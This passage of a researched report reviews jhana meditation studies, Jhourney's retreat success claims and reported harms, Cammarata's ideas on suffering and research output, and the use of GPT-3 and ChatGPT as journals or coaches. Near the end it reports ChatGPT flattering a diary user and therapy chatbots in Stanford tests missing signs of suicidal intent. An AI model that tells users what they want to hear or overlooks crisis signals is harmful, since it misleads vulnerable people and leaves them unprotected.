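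Fell, von Wrede and Cox (2019), epilepsy researchers at the University of Bonn, published a critical commentary on Dennison's study. They thought the bursts were the ordinary alpha rhythm of a person resting with closed eyes, and the slow waves looked to them like interference from sweat. Dennison had recorded his subjects at rest before they meditated but hadn't compared the two conditions, so they argued that it was impossible to tell whether meditation had caused any of the patterns. In his *Response* (2020), Dennison objected that he had called the patterns only reminiscent of sleep and had concluded that a different mechanism produced them. He did not measure pleasure or craving in the study.

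In *Intensive whole-brain 7T MRI case study of volitional control of brain activity* (2023), Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues returned to a single subject but used a much stronger scanner and four hours of scans. They called the study highly exploratory. In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (2025), Treves, Yang and colleagues also studied one meditator, over 27 sessions, and found three patterns of brain activity that distinguished jhana from ordinary thinking.

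The first brain-scan study of a group came from the same laboratory in November 2025. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 meditators who averaged about 20,500 hours of meditation. For comparison, the meditators also recalled the past week and counted down from 10,000 in fives. During jhana, activity fell in regions at the front of the brain and rose in sensory regions towards the back. The participants pressed a button to identify the states, so the study still depends on self-report. But results from 20 people are much harder to dismiss than a single case, and the study is the best evidence so far that something distinctive happens in the brain during jhana.

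The brain research is less informative about pleasure. In 2013 Hagerty's team found more activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that tracks how pleasant people find a reward, while in 2025 Yang's team found less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The two teams used different measures, so their results may not conflict, but together they don't give a clear account of reward. Yang's team also wrote that no trial has yet compared jhana directly with ordinary mindfulness for its effect on well-being.

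Almost all of these subjects had far more practice than Cammarata had in 2021. The scans therefore provide little evidence about whether a beginner can learn jhana meditation in a week, the claim that has drawn most newcomers.

### Jhourney's success rate and reports of harm

That claim comes mainly from Jhourney. Zerfas had hoped that about 30% of people on its retreats would reach a jhana, and told Asterisk that 70% did, with fewer than 40 hours of practice. By August 2024 the company had taken more than 400 people through 16 retreats and put the figure at more than two-thirds. Online retreats then cost $1,100 and in-person ones started at $1,800, so Jhourney has a financial interest in reporting a high success rate. Cammarata is a minor investor, so he has a financial interest in the company too.

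Most of the 43 people on Bajekal's retreat were young, well-paid tech workers who knew the founders or followed meditation accounts on Twitter, so they weren't typical beginners. They had paid to attend in the hope of feeling bliss, and they spent the week with others who hoped for the same.

The count also depends on who decides what a jhana is. After Asparouhova's first session, Zerfas asked whether she had felt joy or euphoria, and calm or contentment, and he later confirmed which jhanas she had reached. Her account is more convincing than most because she had avoided reading descriptions beforehand. But people can learn from such questions which words to use. Many of Jhourney's successes also might not count by the stricter standard of the *Visuddhimagga*.

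Individual accounts vary widely. Asparouhova had previously meditated for about 30 hours and reached the first jhana within an hour. nelhage (2026) followed Jhourney's instructions and entered no jhana in the first three days, but felt more calm and joy on the last day than in years. *I did a jhana meditation retreat in 2024 with Jhourney* compares the practice to a lesser version of a warm bath and reports a possible moment of the first jhana before the bell rang. Jhourney's figure depends partly on whether it would count that as a success.

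The same writer worried that pleasure on demand might weaken people's motivation to do anything else. A facilitator had said that it could change a person's motives in strange ways, and that he had no hobbies and meditated constantly. The writer didn't think one case proved much, since nobody knew what the meditation had replaced. Cammarata reported the opposite of what the writer feared, and no study has tested either claim.

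Research on harm mostly concerns meditation in general. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (2026), 88 of 315 people in an online programme (27.9%) reported bad experiences that they blamed on meditation. For 21 of them (6.7% of the whole group), these experiences interfered with daily life, usually for a day or less. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (2026) cites higher estimates from earlier surveys, in which 31 to 58% of meditators had unpleasant experiences and about 9% had some impairment.

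Jhana retreats may carry more risk than these programmes. *Meditation-related psychological adverse effects, challenging, unpleasant, and negative experiences* links intensive or advanced practice to a higher rate of psychological harm, and *I was trying to save the world* (2025) documents delusion-like ideas among Western Buddhist meditators. Asparouhova had a milder problem. She began slipping into the first jhana unintentionally, which frightened her, but this eased by the next day. None of these sources gives a rate of harm for jhana, so Cammarata's "only positive side effects" may describe his own experience accurately but be poor guidance for other people.

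### How far the posts spread the practice

Cammarata most clearly influenced Alexander, whose essay consists largely of Cammarata's posts and Alexander's reaction to them. Cammarata also taught Chapin directly, and Chapin thanked him for it in the comments.

Zerfas is the most important case, but accounts differ on how he came to understand his experiences. According to Asterisk, he had been entering pleasant states for two years without knowing what they were when he read Cammarata's posts and said, "Oh, that's what that is!" Bajekal reports that he found the framework that explained them in *Right Concentration*, Brasington's instruction book, in 2021. These accounts could both be true. Cammarata recommends the book, so his posts may have led Zerfas to it, though neither Asterisk nor Bajekal reports this. Zerfas left his job at Lyft in 2021 and founded Jhourney with Alex Gruver in 2022.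 It is unclear whether he would have started the company without the posts.

Asparouhova's link to the posts is less direct. She interviewed Zerfas for her article, turned down two invitations to a retreat and accepted the third. She later published her own instructions, so one can trace Cammarata's influence through Zerfas to her readers. By her account, though, she went to the retreat because of Zerfas's persistence and her own curiosity.

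Lady Red Beacham, a pseudonymous Twitter user, started a Discord group for people curious about jhana, and it grew to more than 400 members. Asterisk reports that many members recognised their own experiences only after reading Cammarata, but gives no count. Another pseudonymous user uploaded talks by the teacher Rob Burbea to YouTube, where they drew more than 80,000 views. This happened after Cammarata's posts, but there is no evidence that the posts caused it.

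Interest in jhana was also growing without Cammarata. Khema's students had taught the lighter jhanas for decades, Hagerty's team published its scans eight years before the first posts, and the Qualia Research Institute was discussing the states before he could enter them. Press coverage later brought in more people. Jay Michaelson, a teacher authorised by Brasington, wonders in *What is Meditation For?* whether jhana is "having a moment" and points to a Vox article. Jhourney was still running week-long retreats in July 2026, according to Blue Spirit Costa Rica's *Jhourney In-Person Retreat*. No published survey shows how many attendees first heard of jhana from Cammarata.

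## The posts on psychology and on talking to AI models

Cammarata's posts about the mind cover more than jhana. In archived threads he claims that people suffer because they clench against their experience, and that researchers get more done by spending longer in a good mental state than by being brilliant. The threads show no year, but he had written them by May 2024, when an archive stored a copy. He also posted about using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for personal reflection.

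### Suffering as resistance

Cammarata says suffering comes from clenching and resistance, which meditation can train away. This is true only if resistance to an unpleasant sensation is separate from the sensation itself, causes the suffering, and weakens with practice.

The idea is older than his posts. Shinzen Young, an American meditation teacher who trained in several Buddhist traditions, advises people to observe pain without wanting it to be any different. An essay on such techniques has the theory as its title, *Suffering = Pain × Resistance*:

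suffering = pain × resistance

To use invented numbers, a pain of 6 multiplied by a resistance of 3 gives a suffering of 18. If resistance falls to 1, suffering falls to 6, although the pain is the same. If resistance falls to zero, so does suffering, however bad the pain. The bold part of the theory is the claim that pain and resistance multiply. If they were added instead, someone with the same pain who stopped resisting would still have a suffering of 6. Evidence that meditation makes pain easier to bear fits both versions, so it can't show that resistance is the whole cause of suffering.

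A scientist writing in Scientific American describes a colleague who had dental work on an exposed nerve without an anaesthetic. The colleague directed all his attention to his mouth, as calmly as he could, and for a few minutes felt "bubbles of joy" whenever the dentist touched the tooth. The writer adds that several scientific articles suggest benefits from turning towards discomfort. The dental story fits the formula badly, because removing resistance should reduce suffering to zero, not turn it into joy. The colleague also changed both where he put his attention and how he felt about the pain, so it is unclear which change helped.

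A bigger problem is that nobody has an independent measure of resistance. If a meditator still suffers, a believer in the theory can say that some resistance remains. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, warns that meditation can bring anxiety and discomfort as well as joy, but a believer can explain that anxiety as resistance the meditator had not noticed before. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure clenching separately from suffering, perhaps through muscle tension, and check whether suffering falls when clenching decreases but pain stays the same.

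Reports of success are also hard to interpret. Clearer Thinking's *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026), a podcast episode with Jhourney's co-founder Stephen Zerfas, discusses why one technique makes some people emotionally open and leaves others dissociated, and how meditators can tell equanimity from numbness. Someone who has gone numb might also report less suffering and resistance. Cammarata's experience can't settle this, partly because he thought he was unusually happy before he began.

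It is plausible that struggling against pain often makes it worse and that some people can learn to struggle less, but the stronger claim that suffering consists of resistance goes beyond this evidence.

### Mental state and research output

Cammarata's claim about research can also be written as a simple formula:

output = ability × hours in a good state

Suppose one researcher has an ability of 10 and works one good hour a day, and another has an ability of 6 and works three. Multiplying ability by hours gives a daily output of 10 for the first and 18 for the second.

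Andy Matuschak, a design researcher, offers some support for this in *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*. Task managers and calendars were once essential to him but now help only with the least important parts of his work. For the rest, he has to stare at a confusing problem for a long time, as the mathematician Bill Thurston described, and he finds progress impossible without the right state of mind. If he is right, this kind of work requires a good state of mind, but that doesn't mean state of mind matters more than ability.

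The formula doesn't account for limits on ability like the one Douglas Hofstadter described. Skycak's *The Experience of Maxing Out One's Cognitive Horsepower* quotes Hofstadter, who had loved mathematics all his life but found in his early twenties that he had reached a limit. If a problem can be solved only by someone with an ability of 8, the second researcher in the example will never solve it, however many good hours they have.

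So the claim depends on the kind of research. Much of the curve detector project consisted of steps that a capable person could take if they kept going, such as labelling images by hand. Extra hours of concentration help with work like that, but they may not help with a proof that needs an idea the researcher can't reach.

How much good hours matter to output also depends on who is being compared. Everyone at a leading laboratory has passed a demanding selection for ability. If ability there varies only between 9 and 10, while good hours vary between one and four a day, hours will explain nearly all the differences in output. Ability varies much more among people in general, so it would explain more. Cammarata's description may therefore be accurate for his colleagues without being a general rule.

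Cause and effect could run in either direction, since a week of good results puts most people in a good mood. Matuschak and Hofstadter each describe only their own experience, so they can't tell cause from effect. A better test would change researchers' mental states, for example by randomly assigning some of them to a meditation course, and compare what they produced over a year or more.

The practical advice might be good even if the claim is false. A researcher probably can't do much about their peak ability but can change how they sleep, work and deal with frustration. Changing these may help them more than trying to raise their peak ability, even if the gains are small.

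### GPT-3 as a journal and coach

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a coach, the user starts with a prompt such as "The following is a conversation with a coach" and describes how the coach behaves. The user then writes about what is on their mind, and the model generates the coach's next line, often a question. Each reply is added to the text, and the model processes the whole text again before continuing. The persona and everything the user has revealed exist only in that text, so a new session starts without them.

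Cammarata had a reputation for writing such prompts. In an August 2022 essay on GPT-3, the writer Karlsson (2022) credits him with one that made the model write a debate between two thinkers, and says his own prompting wasn't good enough to get anything like it. Karlsson recommends such debates as a way to explore a subject from several angles, but warns that GPT-3 is unreliable. It had wrongly told him that Linus was the first pope and came from Rome.

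Dan Shipper, who runs the online publication Every, credits Cammarata with the idea of using GPT-3 for personal reflection. In Every's *GPT-3 Is the Best Journal I've Ever Used* (2023), Shipper recalls seeing Cammarata's tweets about it "over the years" and feeling mostly sceptical but somewhat curious. He presents Cammarata as someone with much longer experience of language models who seemed to agree that they could give this kind of support.

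Soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020, early users besides Cammarata had it act as a therapist and help with gratitude journals. The Pudding (2021) published an essay by another OpenAI employee, who consulted GPT-3 about feelings for a man that were still unresolved after two years. Mina Fahmi, rather than Cammarata, gave Shipper the idea of assigning a persona. Fahmi, a Facebook product manager, had good results using Socrates.

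Shipper had GPT-3 play Socrates, the Buddha and Jesus, and liked Socrates best for getting to the root of a problem and finding small steps to solve it. When he got bored, he had the model act as different kinds of therapist. One used Internal Family Systems, which treats the self as made up of many parts. For another, he pasted in a sample dialogue from a book on acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people work out what they value, and told the model to talk to him in the same way. He also used it to keep a gratitude journal. He listed three things he was grateful for, and the model's follow-up questions about the details got him past his stock answers.

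Cammarata had kept a journal for ten years and found that talking to the model had several advantages over paper. He no longer faced a blank page, the questions stayed fresh, and the model restated his thoughts in new words that helped him see them differently. He could use it at any hour without being judged. He thought it came close to an empathic friend for someone who knew how to use it, and could provide some of what a coach or therapist does without replacing either.

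He admitted that OpenAI's interface at the time wasn't designed for conversation, that the model kept no memory of earlier sessions, and that it sometimes repeated its questions. He built his own chatbot to solve the memory problem and planned to release it to Every's paying members, so he had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. He had also been using GPT-3 this way for only a few weeks. In a later essay for Every, *ChatGPT Is the Best Journal I've Ever Used*, he was still often using ChatGPT as a coach, which suggests that the habit lasted, at least for him. He also found the newer GPT-4 less repetitive.

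Shipper also felt that confiding in a machine was somehow hollow, because a machine can so easily say that it understands. He gave the example of Koko, an app on which people support one another. About 4,000 users received messages that GPT-3 had written in whole or in part, and they rated these messages higher than ones written by people alone. But the messages lost their appeal once users learned that GPT-3 had helped write them, and Koko stopped using it. The higher ratings may not be due to GPT-3, because the helpers chose when to use it and may have chosen it for easier cases. Shipper expected the discomfort to fade as people got used to chatbots, much as film audiences stopped minding that the actors weren't in the room.

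### What studies of chatbots found

An experiment from the same period tested how much the prompt matters. For *Exploring The Design of Prompts For Applying GPT-3 based Chatbots*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2022) recruited 945 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each person talked to a GPT-3 chatbot about their mood for five minutes. The prompt made the chatbot a coach or a friend, gave it one of three approaches to helping, and described its manner in one of three ways, for 18 combinations.

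The researchers analysed ratings from 831 participants after excluding those who seemed to answer carelessly. On a five-point scale, the chatbot scored 4.07 for expertise but only 2.98 for trust. Willingness to talk to it again averaged 3.44, and perceived risk averaged 3.51. The researchers found no differences between the prompts. Given the spread of the answers, they could easily have missed a gap of less than about 0.2 points between coach and friend, but a large difference is unlikely.

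This weakens the case for choosing personas as carefully as Shipper did, but only slightly, because a coach and a friend are less distinct than Socrates and a psychoanalyst, and five minutes is a short time. The experiment also can't show whether the chatbot helped, because Kumar and colleagues measured what people thought of it, didn't report whether participants' moods improved, and had no comparison group that did something else.

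The transcripts confirm Shipper's complaint about repetition. One bored participant asked for something to do and kept getting the same suggestions, even after objecting to them. The participant finally told the chatbot that it wasn't the right one to talk to.

People who had sought professional help for their mental health were more willing to talk to the chatbot again (3.65 versus 2.88), though they also saw more risk in it. This correlation may reflect other differences between the groups, but the people most interested in such a chatbot may also be those for whom a bad answer matters most.

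Bad answers were still easy to find in later products. In tests at Stanford, researchers gave therapy chatbots messages that a therapist would recognise as warning signs. Some missed an indirect sign of suicidal intent and answered only the factual question that came with it. Several failed to respond properly to a person who believed they were dead. A healthy adult who uses a chatbot as a diary may never write anything like this, so Shipper could have had a good experience with a tool that was unsafe for someone in crisis.

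A more ordinary risk is flattery. *The Problem with ChatGPT Therapy* (MindSite News, 2025) describes how its writer kept a diary with ChatGPT and came to think that it was working out what he wanted to hear. Shipper had counted ChatGPT's constant acceptance as a benefit. Both may have been reacting to much the same behaviour, which is comforting in the moment but unhelpful when the user is wrong.

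*Introducing CAI Currents* (Essig and deCastro, 2026) describes research in which Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could make someone's beliefs less accurate, pull their judgments away from their real values, or lead them to act against what they care about. This is directly relevant to Shipper's use of GPT-3 as a values coach, since a user who is unsure what they value may be easy to steer. But the study measured the potential for such harm in the text, not whether users were actually harmed.

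Users' accounts differ widely. WBUR (2025) interviewed a woman who spent hundreds of hours over more than seven months with a therapist persona she had created in ChatGPT. She thought it was exactly what she needed to start healing. ChatGPT's warm reply calmed a writer for Prospect who had been very sceptical of AI therapy, and the writer returned to the chatbot repeatedly over the next few weeks. The two habits look alike from the outside, and neither person can know how they would have felt without the chatbot.

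Researchers can answer that question for a group with a randomised trial. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

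Because the participants who gave up AI for longer were chosen at random, the trial is evidence of cause and not only of correlation. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see people. The statistical evidence is also only moderately strong. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the first would still turn up about 3% of the time.

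The trial is weaker evidence about journaling than its title might suggest. Of the participants, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, and Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants described asking other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The effect of a chatbot journal probably also depends on what it replaces. Journaling with GPT-3 reduces a person's contact with others if it replaces calls to a friend, but not if it replaces writing in a notebook.

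*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The polling company Gallup conducted it with the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab and reported the results in November 2026. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

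Shipper's prediction that people would get used to confiding in machines looks partly right. A third of the young people surveyed had tried AI companionship, but in most countries they were more likely to rate it as medium quality than high or low. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

The survey is also a reason to be cautious about personal testimony. Young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it almost exactly as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person, yet those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. Something can relieve loneliness in the moment without making it less frequent, and Shipper's few weeks of notes were better suited to detecting the momentary relief.

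These sources don't show what Cammarata now thinks about how AI affects people's minds. Karlsson and Shipper wrote in 2022 and 2023 about even older posts, and neither reports his opinion on loneliness, flattery or dependence. Digg's topic counts don't show whether his 2026 posts connected AI with consciousness, or whether he had changed his mind about confiding in a language model.
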